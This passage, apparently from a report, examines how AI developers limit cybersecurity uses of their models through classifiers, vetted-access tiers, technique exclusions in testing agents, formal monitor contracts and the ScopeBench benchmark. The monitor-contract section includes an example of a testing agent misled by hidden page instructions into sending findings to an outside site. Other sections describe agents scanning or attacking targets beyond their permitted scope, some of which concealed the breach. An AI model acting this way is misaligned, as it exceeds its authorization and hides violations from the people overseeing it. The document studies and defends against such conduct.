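A developer can accept this arithmetic and still defend the classifier. A refused student loses a few minutes, whereas a successful attack could shut down a hospital, so it may be reasonable to block 53 honest requests to stop one malicious one. Linder and colleagues note that a small share of cyberattacks causes a disproportionate amount of the total harm, which is why they rate the danger of each reply separately but add up the benefits across all users. Anthropic gave a similar reason for accepting many false refusals in biology, where it said misuse could be catastrophic. It also deliberately blocks some cybersecurity requests that are probably harmless, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

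If each false refusal costs the user $20 in lost time (another invented figure), the 4,995 false refusals cost about $100,000. The classifier is then worth having if the 95 blocked requests would otherwise have caused more than about $1,050 of damage each, on average. A single serious break-in could easily cause $100,000 of damage.

But blocking a request doesn't always prevent an attack, because the attacker can switch to an open-weight model, as Hugging Face did. The open-weight models that Saebo and colleagues tested succeeded at around 60% of the risky tasks the researchers could check. If only one blocked attacker in ten gives up, the average damage per prevented attack has to exceed about $10,500 to justify the refusals. The case for blocking is strongest when a model can do something dangerous that freely available models can't.

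A false refusal can also cost far more than $20. If an AI agent refuses to analyze a company's logs during a break-in, the company may lose hours while the attacker is still inside. Such cases are probably rare, but the worst attacks are rare too, and a fair comparison has to include both.

Whether a refusal is worthwhile depends on the kind of request. Refusing to read a web shop's headers would prevent almost no harm, since anyone with a browser can see them. Refusing to run exploits against unknown servers could prevent a great deal of harm and would affect few honest users. Requests to prove a flaw in software the user claims to own are the hardest to judge, because the proof would help both defenders and thieves who have copied the code.

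A developer has options besides simply allowing or refusing a request. For intrusion alarms, *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes rules for how long to wait before responding, as a middle course between acting on every alarm and ignoring them all. Waiting works less well when an agent can do damage with its next request. Irregular lists three other options: allow the request and monitor what follows, refuse it and monitor the user, or allow it after the user passes some form of verification.

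## Deciding who may use which techniques

Anthropic and OpenAI both block the riskier kinds of security work for the general public and lift some of those blocks for users they have vetted. Their rules therefore depend on both the technique and the user. Google does not appear to publish comparable rules for its Gemini models.

### Anthropic's four categories

In its 2026 post on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity uses into four categories and explains which ones its classifiers should block.

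| Category | Anthropic's reason | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Far more useful to attackers than to defenders, openly criminal, or extremely harmful | Ransomware; denial of service; sabotage of power or water systems; evading antivirus software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Very harmful if misused, but part of security professionals' daily work | Penetration testing; password attacks; exploit development | Block for now |
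| Low-risk dual use | Tends to help defense more than attack | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other tools can find; testing encryption protocols | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Little or no chance of abuse | Secure coding; installing patches; log analysis; security training | Allow |

Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly use some of the techniques it prohibits, including defense evasion (avoiding detection by security software) and data exfiltration (copying stolen data to a place its owner doesn't control). A red team, which imitates attackers to test an organization's response, may need both to find out whether anyone notices. Anthropic prohibits them anyway because they can do so much harm and are so common in real attacks.

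For high-risk work, Anthropic says the difference between a legitimate case and a harmful one is context: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" A penetration tester and a criminal may send a server identical commands, and a classifier that receives only the commands can't determine who sent them or whether they were authorized. Anthropic therefore planned to block the whole category until it had better ways to limit access to people it knew it could trust.

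The categories depend on more than technique. Some high-risk items are defined by their target, such as an industrial control system, a telephone network or a stock exchange. Looking for a flaw also counts as high-risk if other widely available models could not easily find it. These classifiers don't cover deceiving people without malware, though Anthropic's general rules forbid it. Portugal's law and CISA's template both rule it out too.

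### The safety margin

Anthropic also deliberately blocks some requests that it would prefer to allow. Its classifiers make mistakes near the point where high-risk work begins, so some attacks would get through if it started blocking there. It therefore starts blocking at a lower level of risk. The blocked requests that fall below the high-risk point make up what it calls the safety margin, which includes many low-risk uses and some benign ones.

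Anthropic can widen or narrow the margin. It set a wider margin for Fable 5 than for earlier models, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through.

When the margin is wide, the four categories are a poor guide to what a user will be allowed to do. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the safeguards on the company's generally available models "block most cyber work". Someone who had read only the list of low-risk and benign uses would probably expect less blocking.

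The classifiers also differ from the rules that users agree to, since the classifiers mostly go by the type of work and the rules depend on permission. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids finding or exploiting vulnerabilities without the system owner's authorization. It permits legal security testing on systems that the user owns or operates, with the owner's authorization, or under a bug-bounty programme.

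The policy and the classifiers can lead to opposite results for the web shop. An owner who asks Fable 5 to test the shop's search box for injection is following the policy, but the classifiers should block the request. A competitor who has the model read the shop's headers and look up matching flaws will probably not be blocked, although this is arguably a search for vulnerabilities without permission. Anthropic accepts that a block does not by itself mean the user broke the policy.

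### The Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic vets security professionals who need more than its general models offer. From April 2026, Project Glasswing gave organizations that secure critical software access to Claude Mythos, Anthropic's model family with the strongest hacking abilities. A separate Cyber Verification Program gave vetted teams fewer blocks on other Claude models. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that Anthropic combined the two programs in October.

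The combined program has three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out:

| Tier | Work covered | Who may apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response; malware analysis; checking whether reported flaws are real | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing; exploit development; building offensive tools | Organizations | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
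| Specialized Access | Authorized testing of critical infrastructure; research into the most severe techniques | Organizations | 25 | None |

The Fable 5 post had called incident response and malware analysis benign, so Defense Access partly restores benign work that the safety margin blocks.

Anthropic asks for more evidence at higher tiers. An individual who wants Defense Access shows a government photo ID, describes their security work, and may have to take a live selfie. An organization gives its legal name, address and registration number, and attests that it protects its accounts with more than a password.

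Red Team Access requires evidence of experience in offensive testing. A testing firm can qualify with one proof that Anthropic can check independently, such as a recognized accreditation or recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without such a proof needs all of the following:

- a business registration at least a year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with offensive security certificates
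- a statement of work, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.

A company's in-house red team must show that the company has an established security program, name its leader, and provide evidence of its skills. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. All Red Team applicants attest to further controls, including background checks and restrictions on outgoing network traffic.

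Applicants for Specialized Access must show that they are authorized to test systems such as power grids or interbank transfer infrastructure. They must also explain which activities they can't carry out with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government. Most power grid operators need the model for defense and can use the lowest tier, so running a grid is not enough to qualify.

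By default, approval covers only an organization's own systems and its independent bug-bounty work. A firm that tests clients' systems needs a second approval, usually for what Anthropic calls a managed service, in which the firm's staff run the model and the client receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed.

### What vetted users still may not do

In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request with a stated malicious intent. It gives these as examples, so it may prohibit other things too.

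The program's earlier rules, in Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, offered a single level of access. Approval lifted blocks on high-risk dual use but left prohibited uses blocked. Anthropic said prohibited uses, such as mass data exfiltration and ransomware code, had little or no legitimate defensive application. That claim is hard to reconcile with the Fable 5 post, which says defenders regularly use exfiltration.

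The table compares the Fable 5 post with the October rules for vetted users.

| Activity | Fable 5 post | October rules for vetted users |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Prohibited | Prohibited in every tier |
| Destroying data | Prohibited | Mass destruction prohibited in every tier |
| Ransomware | Prohibited | Extortion prohibited in every tier; ransomware code not mentioned |
| Defense evasion and exfiltration | Prohibited | Not mentioned |
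| Penetration testing and exploit development | Blocked as high-risk | Red Team Access |
| Testing power grids and bank transfer systems | Blocked as high-risk | Specialized Access |
| Election interference | Not mentioned | Prohibited in every tier |

Some vetted users can probably now use defense evasion, which was previously forbidden. Red Team Access covers "adversary emulation", or imitating real attackers, which is hard to do without trying to avoid detection. It also covers developing offensive tools, some of which would have counted as malware under the Fable 5 post. But these are only examples of what it covers, so they can't confirm that any particular forbidden technique is now allowed.

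The Fable 5 post named many methods, such as hidden channels for controlling a hacked machine. The October list mostly names effects and aims, much as Portugal's law and CISA's template do.

### OpenAI's path to Daybreak

In February 2026, OpenAI began vetting security users through a pilot based on identity and trust. It explained in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from a developer planning to fix them or from someone planning an attack. The wording is the same either way, so the company wanted to know more about who was asking.

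By the summer, OpenAI offered three levels of access. Ordinary users had its general model, GPT-5.5, with standard safeguards. Verified defenders had the same model with more precise safeguards, for work such as malware analysis. A smaller group could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialized model for authorized penetration testing and exploit development.

In August, OpenAI reorganized this access into two tiers of Daybreak, its range of security products. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes Daybreak Blue as the starting point for most defenders and Daybreak Red as the tier for vulnerability research, exploit validation and security testing. OpenAI measured how often its models responded to advanced requests, such as those about bypassing a login or chaining exploits.

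| Model | Access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Red | 95.0% |

Blue removes the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol but doesn't change the model, which still refused nearly all of these requests. Red provides a different model that OpenAI trained to refuse less. A developer who wants to open a class of techniques to vetted users may therefore have to change the model as well as the filters. The test covered only advanced work of the kind that Red is for, so the 2.0% figure doesn't show how useful Blue is for other work.

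By late November, what each tier allowed also depended on the model. OpenAI gave users with Blue, the only tier individuals could apply for, fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but it applied standard safeguards to the newer GPT-6.2 Astra unless the customer had Red. A verified Blue user could therefore get help from Sol with a request that Astra refused.

Using GPT-6 Cyber, a specialized model released on November 5, required another approval. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI first offered it to a small number of approved customers because of concerns that it could "supercharge cyberattacks" in the wrong hands. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the company trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set.

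Approved users must also agree not to commit cyber abuse, which OpenAI defines as compromising the integrity, confidentiality or availability of an information system. The definition includes dual-use work done "with malicious intent, without proper authorization, or in excess of granted authorization".

This definition depends on the tester's intent and permission rather than the technique, so the same injection test can be abuse or ordinary work. Any one of the three conditions is enough to make a test abuse. A well-meaning researcher who injects commands into a stranger's online shop commits abuse, as does a hired tester who goes beyond the contract. The wording resembles that of the American hacking law, but it also covers permitted access with a bad purpose, which the law does not cover under *Van Buren*. A company can set stricter terms for its own customers.

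### The web shop under both schemes

Neither company discusses a case quite like the web shop, but their rules suggest these answers:

| Request | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Read the shop's headers and look up known flaws | General models, probably | Standard access, probably |
| Scan the shop's ports | Low-risk, so general models in principle, but often blocked | Unclear |
| Review the shop's own code for simple injection flaws | General models | Standard access |
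| Try injection or SSRF on the live shop | Red Team Access | Daybreak Red |
| Flood the shop with traffic to see whether it stays up | Forbidden in every tier | Unclear |

For an unknown user, both companies come close to the web-shop rule, since they would allow header analysis and block injection and SSRF on a live site. They would also help someone who has the shop's code find injection flaws in it without attacking anything. This is useful to an owner whose developer can supply the code, but less useful to one who rents the shop's software from another company.

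The owner still can't easily get the live test. Anthropic intends Defense Access for people who regularly do security work, and a shopkeeper is unlikely to qualify for Red Team Access. The realistic route is to hire a testing firm that Anthropic has approved for client work. OpenAI similarly lets approved partners use its models in security products and client work, according to its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*. It also offers a plugin for Codex, its coding agent, that supports authorized security assessments. This may give some owners a more direct route.

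### What a verified identity adds

The main argument for checking identity is that it shows a developer who its users are, which a list of techniques does not. A developer that knows nothing about its users must either offer exploit development to everyone or refuse it to everyone. With verification, it can offer exploit development to testing firms without offering it to strangers.

A great deal of useful work may depend on who is allowed to use which techniques. According to Claims Journal, Glasswing's partners, which Anthropic selected, found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. The number comes from Anthropic, which surveyed some of the partners, and it doesn't show how many of the flaws a model with ordinary safeguards would have found. Even so, it's a large amount of repair work for those organizations.

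Vetting also raises the number of honest requests blocked for each malicious one, because fewer requests come from attackers. In the invented example in which 100 of 100,000 security requests came from attackers, a classifier blocked about 53 honest requests for every malicious one. If only 10 of 100,000 requests from vetted users came from attackers, the same classifier would block 9.5 malicious requests on average and about 5,000 honest ones, or roughly 526 honest requests for each malicious one. This is a reason to loosen the filter for vetted users.

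Knowing who users are also helps after misuse. Anthropic requires most members of its program to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse. If an approved account attacks a stranger's shop, Anthropic should have a name and a record of the requests. That would deter an employee of an established firm more than a criminal with a forged passport.

### Who has trouble getting in

Both schemes favor established organizations. A new testing firm may have skilled staff but no accreditation, and Anthropic's alternative route requires a year of registration and evidence of recent work. Independent researchers can't apply for either company's penetration testing tier, however good their record. Anthropic lets bug-bounty hunters into Defense Access, where they can check whether a flaw is real, but exploit development requires Red Team Access. The line between checking a flaw and developing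 an exploit is uncertain, since even security experts often disagree about how close a proof of concept is to a usable attack.

Jen Ellis raised a similar objection to Britain's plan to protect only accredited researchers. Anthropic's program is considerably more open than that plan, because it doesn't limit Defense Access to one nationality or require professional accreditation. Being turned down by Anthropic also only means losing access to a tool, while someone the British defence doesn't cover could face prosecution.

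Some reasons for exclusion have little to do with an organization's skill or honesty. In an earlier October version of its program page, Anthropic said it considers the legal environment where an organization operates, including the risk that someone could force it to hand over its access. It is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. The US government takes part in each review for the highest tier, so access for a foreign company that tests power grids depends partly on how the government views that company. Anthropic said it was working with the government to admit more organizations in the US and abroad.

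A thief could register a company and build a convincing website in an afternoon, so a developer who accepted those as proof would verify very little. A year-old registration and a client reference that the developer can check are harder to fake, but requiring them means that some honest testers must spend their first year without tools that their larger competitors have.

Overly tight restrictions could also leave systems less secure. In June 2026, dozens of security leaders warned that the Trump administration's restrictions on Anthropic might weaken American cyber defenses, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They were objecting to government action, whereas a tiered program at least lets defenders qualify for access. But if small firms can't meet its conditions, their clients lose some of the same protection.

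### Permission for each target

Anthropic can verify a testing firm once, but the firm needs separate permission for every system it tests. An approved tester might have a contract to test one web shop but enter another shop's address by mistake. The tester's identity would still be genuine, and their access tier would allow the same injection tests on both shops.

Anthropic requires in-house teams to confirm that each test is approved in advance, which is sensible but relies on their word. Its published list of evidence for outside testing firms doesn't include this confirmation, even though these firms test other people's systems. Anthropic's usage policy still requires them to have the owner's authorization. OpenAI likewise tells Daybreak users that being approved for Daybreak doesn't authorize them to test a system unless they own it or have explicit permission to test it.

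Even if the developer asked to see a contract, it wouldn't always prove that the test was authorized. The two testers arrested at the Iowa courthouse were professionals with authorization papers, but the sheriff disputed their client's right to issue them. A developer could ask users to prove they control the website they want to test by placing a code on it. This would catch mistyped addresses and stop most thieves, but it wouldn't show that the shop's hosting company had agreed to the test.

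### Misused accounts

Verification also fails if someone misuses a verified account. A criminal who steals a tester's login gets the tester's access, and an employee who decides to rob a client already has that access. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry additional risks from misuse and from the models' own behavior.

The risk grows with the number of users. Suppose each user has a 0.1% chance per year of having their account stolen, and that the thefts are independent of each other. The chance that an organization with *n* users suffers at least one theft is

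1 − 0.999ⁿ.

This comes to about 2.5% a year for Specialized Access, with up to 25 users, and about 7.2% for Red Team Access, with up to 75. For an organization with 1,000 users, it would be 63%. The 0.1% figure is invented, and one break-in at a firm could expose many accounts at once, but the calculation shows why it makes sense to limit the number of users for the most dangerous techniques.

Both companies also try to make accounts harder to steal. OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to have hardware security keys since September 2026. Anthropic requires phishing-resistant logins for its two higher tiers and will extend this requirement to Defense Access on December 15. These measures do little to stop a dishonest employee, who logs in normally.

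The bans that remain after approval matter most in these cases, and they haven't always held. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes getting approval within days under Anthropic's earlier program and finding that its ban on writing ransomware was not strictly enforced.

Another option is to give people a security model's results without access to the model. Anthropic argues in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that direct access is the riskiest arrangement because a malicious user can try to steer the model. A product that returns only a patch or a security alert gives that user much less to work with, though Anthropic notes elsewhere that attackers can sometimes build an exploit by studying a patch.

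This works best for checking source code, because users must already have the code they want to scan. A product that tests live websites needs only an address, so a thief can enter the address of someone else's shop. Anthropic accepts applications for such products only for defensive work under Defense Access, so a self-service tool that tries injection on live shops would probably not qualify.

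## Writing technique limits into a testing agent

Whoever sets up a security test has to specify what the agent may do on a particular website, and software has to enforce those limits. Approval to use a powerful model doesn't include them. Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), offers a testing product called AWS Security Agent that lets customers set several kinds of limit, including limits by technique. AWS made the product generally available in March (AWS, 2026) and now calls it Continuum for penetration testing.

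### What the product controls

A customer gives the agent a web address and, if the site has a login, a username and password. Before the test starts, customers must prove they control the site by adding a code to its DNS records, which connect its name to a server, or by publishing the code on the site. This check can't show that everyone concerned has agreed to the test, so AWS makes customers responsible for having authorization for every system the test may affect.

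During the test, the network blocks requests to any address the customer hasn't listed. AWS's *NetworkTrafficRule*, a reference page for programmers, describes the rules that control this. Each rule can only allow or deny a pattern of web addresses, so a customer can't write one that blocks a testing technique.

Customers can also list addresses that the agent may visit but not test, such as the service that handles a shop's payments. According to AWS's *Create a penetration test*, the agent needs access to these addresses to log in and move around the site. The network must allow requests to the payment service, so preventing attacks on it depends on controlling what the agent sends.

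AWS limits how fast the agent sends requests, to avoid overloading the site. Customers can't adjust this speed, so if the site struggles, they can only stop the test. *Pentest* (2026), Pulumi's reference page for the agent's settings, also lists an optional cap on billable hours.

To reduce damage, AWS instructs the agent to use inputs with the least possible effect. If the agent finds a SQL injection flaw, for example, it should prove it by reading the database's version number rather than by deleting a table. Reading the version number would also be the better choice under Belgium's test of necessity, and it would rank low on Palo Alto Networks' scale.

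AWS describes the limits on load as deterministic, meaning that fixed software rules enforce them. The preference for mild inputs is an instruction to a language model, so it is less certain to hold. AWS warns that the agent could still trigger unintended behavior in a site. For instance, an agent that submits a shop's order form to test it might place a real order. AWS therefore recommends testing a version of the site that isn't yet in public use.

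### Excluding a risk type

AWS names 13 risk types that customers can include or exclude, among them SQL injection, SSRF and path traversal (reaching files outside the folder a website is meant to serve). None is called "injection", so to forbid it, the web shop's owner would have to exclude at least SQL injection, command injection, code injection and cross-site scripting, which plants a script in a page that other people open.

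The version of the list for programmers, in AWS's *Pentest*, has 28 entries. Some are techniques, such as SQL injection, SSRF and the use of default credentials. Others are effects, such as file deletion, database modification and denial of service. The list also includes "other" and "unknown".

The reference page doesn't define the entries, and some seem to overlap. If an owner excludes "database access" but not SQL injection, using injection to read the database's version number would seem both forbidden and allowed. An owner who excludes "database modification" might hope that injection tests will only read data, but the list doesn't guarantee this.

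AWS advises customers to exclude a risk type only if it is irrelevant to their application or they want to test it separately. To protect a site from harm, it suggests using a separate list of paths the agent should avoid, such as a page that deletes records. An owner who fears damage would therefore do better to block the dangerous page than to exclude a technique.

AWS also states that findings can come from following leads across "a combination of these risk categories", which follows from the agent's design. According to an AWS post on that design, the agent begins with preset tasks for each major risk type. It then uses what it has found to write new tasks for the site it is testing, some of which link several weaknesses together. It gives the tasks to worker agents, each configured for a risk type. The workers also have general tools, including one that runs code and one that sends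 many variations of an input.

Excluding SQL injection presumably removes the preset tasks for it, but AWS does not explain whether the exclusion also restricts tasks the agent writes for itself. For example, a worker looking for path traversal might find a file describing the shop's database, and the agent might then plan to test whether the search box can reach that database. That test could count as following up on path traversal, which is allowed, or as SQL injection, which is excluded.

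It is safest to treat an exclusion as an instruction about what the agent should look for, because requests of the excluded kind may still reach the site. Customers can't review the plan beforehand, because the agent forms it while exploring. They can watch the log and stop the test, but by then the request has arrived. An exclusion is therefore good enough for an owner who has already paid another firm to test for injection and wants to save time, but not for one whose old database might fail under an injection test.

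### Putting the rule outside the model

In *Agentic Security*, Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) argue against relying on a model's instructions to enforce scope or budgets, because instructions don't filter what the system executes. They want a fixed program between the model and its tools to decide whether each action goes ahead. More capable models would still need such a program, since Caldwell and colleagues found that obedience to a stated scope doesn't rise in step with capability.

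Such a program can itself have faults. NeuroSploit, an open-source testing agent, uses a signed permission file that names the hosts it may test. Its developer ran six checks on this mechanism, and five went as intended (dos Santos, 2026, *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses*). For example, the software refused a permission file that someone had altered and one signed with the wrong key. In the sixth check, the main target lay outside the permission, but the agent scanned it anyway because the software didn't refuse such a target at the start.

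Even a correct program needs an exact rule to apply. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) proposes a language for writing such rules as contracts. A program called a monitor checks each action the agent proposes against the contract and blocks the action if it fails any part.

| Part of the contract | What it settles | In the paper's example |
|---|---|---|
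| Scope | Which targets the agent may reach | The subdomains of example.com |
| Allowed effects | Which kinds of action it may take | GET and HEAD requests |
| Forbidden effects | Which kinds it may never take, even if another part allows them | Using local files; starting programs |
| Budgets | How much of something it may use | 10,000 requests |
| Disclosure | Where its findings may go | The operator's dashboard |

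David and colleagues use "effect" to mean an action the monitor can observe, such as sending a web request or opening a file, rather than what that action then does to the target.

### Six requests under one contract

In the paper's example, a security firm sends an agent to test a client's websites. The client allows only two HTTP methods, GET and HEAD. A method is the word at the start of a web request that specifies the requested action. GET requests a page, and HEAD requests only the page's headers. The client doesn't allow POST, which sends data to the server, as when someone submits a login form.

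Even the scope takes some work to write down. "All subdomains of example.com" may include subdomains that lead to another company's servers or to private addresses inside the client's network. The contract's author has to settle such cases in advance. Software then turns the pattern into a list of network addresses and ports, leaving out private addresses unless the author has approved them. The monitor will enforce the contract as written, including any mistakes.

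The budget requires the monitor to remember what has already happened. It allows a new request *e* after earlier requests *e*₁ to *e*ₖ only if

cost(*e*) + cost(*e*₁) + … + cost(*e*ₖ) ≤ *B*,

where *B* is the budget. Here each request costs 1 and *B* is 10,000. After 9,999 requests, the monitor would allow one more and block the next.

The agent then attempts six requests:

| Request | Decision | Reason |
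|---|---|---|
| 1. GET a list of users from api.example.com | Allow | The host is in scope and the method is allowed |
| 2. HEAD to login.example.com | Allow | The host is in scope and the method is allowed |
| 3. GET an admin page from api.example.com, which redirects the agent to admin.example-corp.com | Allow | The address the agent asked for is in scope |
| 4. GET a page from admin.example-corp.com | Block | The host is out of scope |
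| 5. POST a login attempt containing SQL injection to api.example.com | Block | The contract doesn't allow POST |
| 6. GET an address on an outside site, with collected data attached | Block | The host is out of scope, and findings may go only to the dashboard |

Between the third and fourth requests, a permitted page sends the agent to a domain with a similar name that may not belong to the client. The monitor doesn't need to determine who owns that domain, because the contract doesn't list it.

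Before the sixth request, the agent had read a page on the client's site containing hidden instructions to send its findings elsewhere. The monitor would block the request whether the agent had been fooled, had malfunctioned or had its own reason for making it. Blocked requests don't count against the budget, so the agent has 9,997 requests left after all six.

The monitor blocks the fifth request because it uses POST, not because it contains an injection, so this isn't a technique limit at work. The monitor would also have blocked an ordinary username and password sent to the same page, since logging in there requires POST.

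The monitor couldn't have based its decision on the injection, because its record of a web request has no field for the content or for the part of the address after the host name. The record contains the destination, port, transport protocol, method, size, time and the agent's identity. The formal version of the third request therefore doesn't show that the agent asked for an admin page. Many search boxes send the visitor's words in a GET request, so this contract would not restrict what the agent typed into the web shop's search box.

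### What the proofs cover

David and colleagues prove that an agent working through the monitor can't break the contract's rules on targets, methods and budgets. At the start, the agent has done nothing, so it has broken no rule. The monitor then checks each action the agent proposes. If the action complies, the monitor adds it to the record. If not, the monitor blocks it and leaves the record unchanged. The record therefore never contains a violation, however long the test runs. David and colleagues checked the core of the argument with Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

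The main attraction of this result is that it doesn't depend on how the model behaves, so a developer could replace the model with a newer one and keep the same guarantee. The guarantee holds only if every action passes through the monitor and the monitor records each one correctly. David and colleagues leave both conditions to whoever builds the product, and the fault in NeuroSploit shows that building such checks correctly takes care.

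The monitor also needs access to whatever the contract refers to. Websites normally encrypt their traffic, so a check on the network can detect which machine a request is going to but not its method. A check on methods has to happen before encryption, for instance inside the tool the agent uses to send requests.

David and colleagues show that no program can inspect every possible tool before the agent gets it and correctly decide which ones are safe to run without further checks. Suppose a tool runs a long calculation and takes a forbidden action if the calculation ever finishes. To certify the tool, an inspector would have to know whether the calculation finishes, and no general method can determine that. The inspector could reject every doubtful tool, but would then reject some harmless ones. The monitor avoids this problem because it only has to check the current action.

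Two contracts can also be combined into one that allows only what both allow, forbids whatever either forbids, and uses the smaller budget, provided both measure usage in the same way. This would suit the web shop, where the owner and the hosting company may each have conditions, though someone still has to ask the hosting company for its conditions. If the owner permits GET, HEAD and POST with 10,000 requests, and the hosting company permits GET and HEAD with 2,000, the agent may use GET and HEAD with 2,000 requests.

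David and colleagues offer no proof about the content of a permitted request. They suggest a separate layer of software that inspects what the agent is about to send, tries to classify its purpose, and can refer doubtful cases to a person. They call this layer best-effort and give no figures for how often it would miss an injection or block something harmless.

### Why "no injection" is harder to enforce than "only this host"

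To enforce "only this host", the monitor checks each request's destination against a list. It has both before the request is sent, and the result doesn't depend on what the shop's server does later.

Whether a request is an injection depends on the program that receives it. Su and Wassermann, in *The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications*, made this precise in 2006. A web application builds a database query by inserting a visitor's text into a query that the programmer has partly written. Normally the text fills a single slot, such as a name or a number, and the rest of the query keeps its structure. Under their definition, a SQL injection attack occurs when two conditions hold:

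- the finished query is one that the database can interpret
- some of the visitor's text does more than fill a slot that the programmer meant it to fill.

Both conditions concern the finished query, which the agent's monitor never sees. If the web shop treats everything in its search box as plain text, nothing the agent types there is a SQL injection under this definition, however hostile it looks. The same input is an injection if the shop has the flaw. The agent is running the test to find out whether the flaw exists, so it can't know beforehand whether it will break the rule.

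Su and Wassermann built an exact checker. It marks the visitor's text as it enters the application, follows it into the query, and blocks the query if the text has changed the query's structure. In their evaluation, it made no mistakes and added about three milliseconds per query. But it runs on the web server, between the application and its database, so the agent's developer can't install it on a client's site. If the site's owner installed it, it would block real attackers too, leaving little reason to limit the agent.

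A monitor on the agent's side would have to use a broader rule, such as "send nothing that looks like a database command". It could enforce that rule up to a point, but it would have to judge what looks like a command. Su and Wassermann note that an application that forbids apostrophes, which have a special meaning in database queries, may turn away a customer called O'Brian. The stricter the filter, the more ordinary searches it would interfere with and the fewer injection tests it would let through. Developers face the same trade-off when they set classifiers to block requests from users.

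SSRF poses a similar problem. The monitor sees only the agent's in-scope request to the shop, so limiting the agent's targets does little to restrict where the shop's server sends its own requests.

### Comparing the five kinds of limit

A monitor can check limits on targets, methods and rates by reading or counting, while limits on effects and techniques depend on what happens inside the target. Every kind of limit makes the test less effective in some way.

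| Limit on | Example | What software can check it against | What the test loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Only the shop's own site | A list of addresses fixed in advance | Weaknesses in connected systems, such as a supplier's server |
| Method | GET and HEAD only | The method in each request | Most logins and forms, and whatever lies behind them |
| Rate | Five requests a second | A count and a clock | Time, or coverage if the test has a deadline |
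| Effect | No changes to data | The target's records afterwards, or a prediction beforehand | Proof of flaws that only a change would reveal |
| Technique | No injection | The receiving program, if the owner gives access; otherwise the look of the request | Any answer about that class of weakness |

HTTP methods are easy to check but only loosely related to harm. CodeWall's *Exclusions*, from the documentation of another testing agent, suggests blocking DELETE requests to keep the agent from deleting data, and allowing only GET and POST for tests that mostly read data. The contract in the example forbids POST. With POST, an agent can log in and test much more of a shop, but it can also place orders. Even without POST, an agent may still change something, because a website can attach any action to any method. For example, a contract limited to GET would have let the mock helpdesk agent take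 over its ticket.

A rate limit has to specify a period of time as well as a number of requests. The example's budget of 10,000 requests has no time limit, so an agent could use it all within minutes and overload a small site. David and colleagues say their language would need an extension to cover limits per minute. Such limits mainly make testing slower. At five requests a second, 10,000 requests take about 33 minutes, and at one request every five seconds they take nearly 14 hours.

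An owner who cares about effects can check them on a copy of the site by comparing the copy's database before and after the test. On the live site, that comparison comes too late to prevent harm, so a monitor has to predict what each request will do.

The web shop's owner could get most of the intended benefit of the technique rule without mentioning injection. Reading headers usually takes only HEAD requests to pages the owner can list in advance. If a developer wrote out each request in full and the agent could only choose among them, the agent could not add hostile input, and nobody would have to decide what counts as injection. But the agent would then be working through a fixed list of checks, as a conventional scanner does.

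## Checking that an agent keeps to its limits

An agent that chooses its own steps can break any rule that outside software doesn't enforce. Its final report may not reveal this, because the agent can describe a flaw equally well whether it used permitted or forbidden means to find it. Anyone relying on the rule therefore has to test the agent beforehand, read the full record of its actions, or watch it work. Caldwell and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode published ScopeBench in September 2026 to measure how often agents exceed their limits.

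### Tasks that an obedient agent cannot finish

ScopeBench has 30 tasks, each on its own mock website. In each task, the agent must find a secret code, called a flag, and write it to a file. The agent can get the flag only by doing something the task's rules forbid, such as using someone else's password or moving on to an internal system. The permitted parts of the site look promising but don't lead to the flag.

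Eight models each attempted all 30 tasks three times under each of three sets of instructions. The first set gave no limits, to test whether the model could do the task at all. The second stated the limits in a short, casual message, and the third in a formal brief like those of bug-bounty programmes. This produced 2,160 recorded runs, of which 1,440 had limits.

An agent working under limits can submit the correct flag only by breaking the rules, and a simple program can check for this. The program found 227 such runs.

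A missing flag proves much less, because the agent may have obeyed, lacked the skill to find the flag, or tried something forbidden and failed. Some agents took the flag by forbidden means, realized they had gone out of scope, and then searched for a permitted route until they ran out of turns. They never handed in the flag, so the program recorded an ordinary failure.

Caldwell and colleagues therefore had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judge the runs that the program couldn't settle. The judge could search everything the agent had done and had a detailed list of what each task forbade, but it wasn't told which model it was grading. To report a violation, it had to cite the action and the rule it broke. A forbidden request counted as a violation even if the website refused it, but thinking about making one didn't.

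The judge found another 331 violations. In 46 of them, the flag appears in the record of what the agent saw, which proves that the agent broke its limits. The only evidence for the other 285 is the judge's reading.

### Reading a ticket and reassigning it

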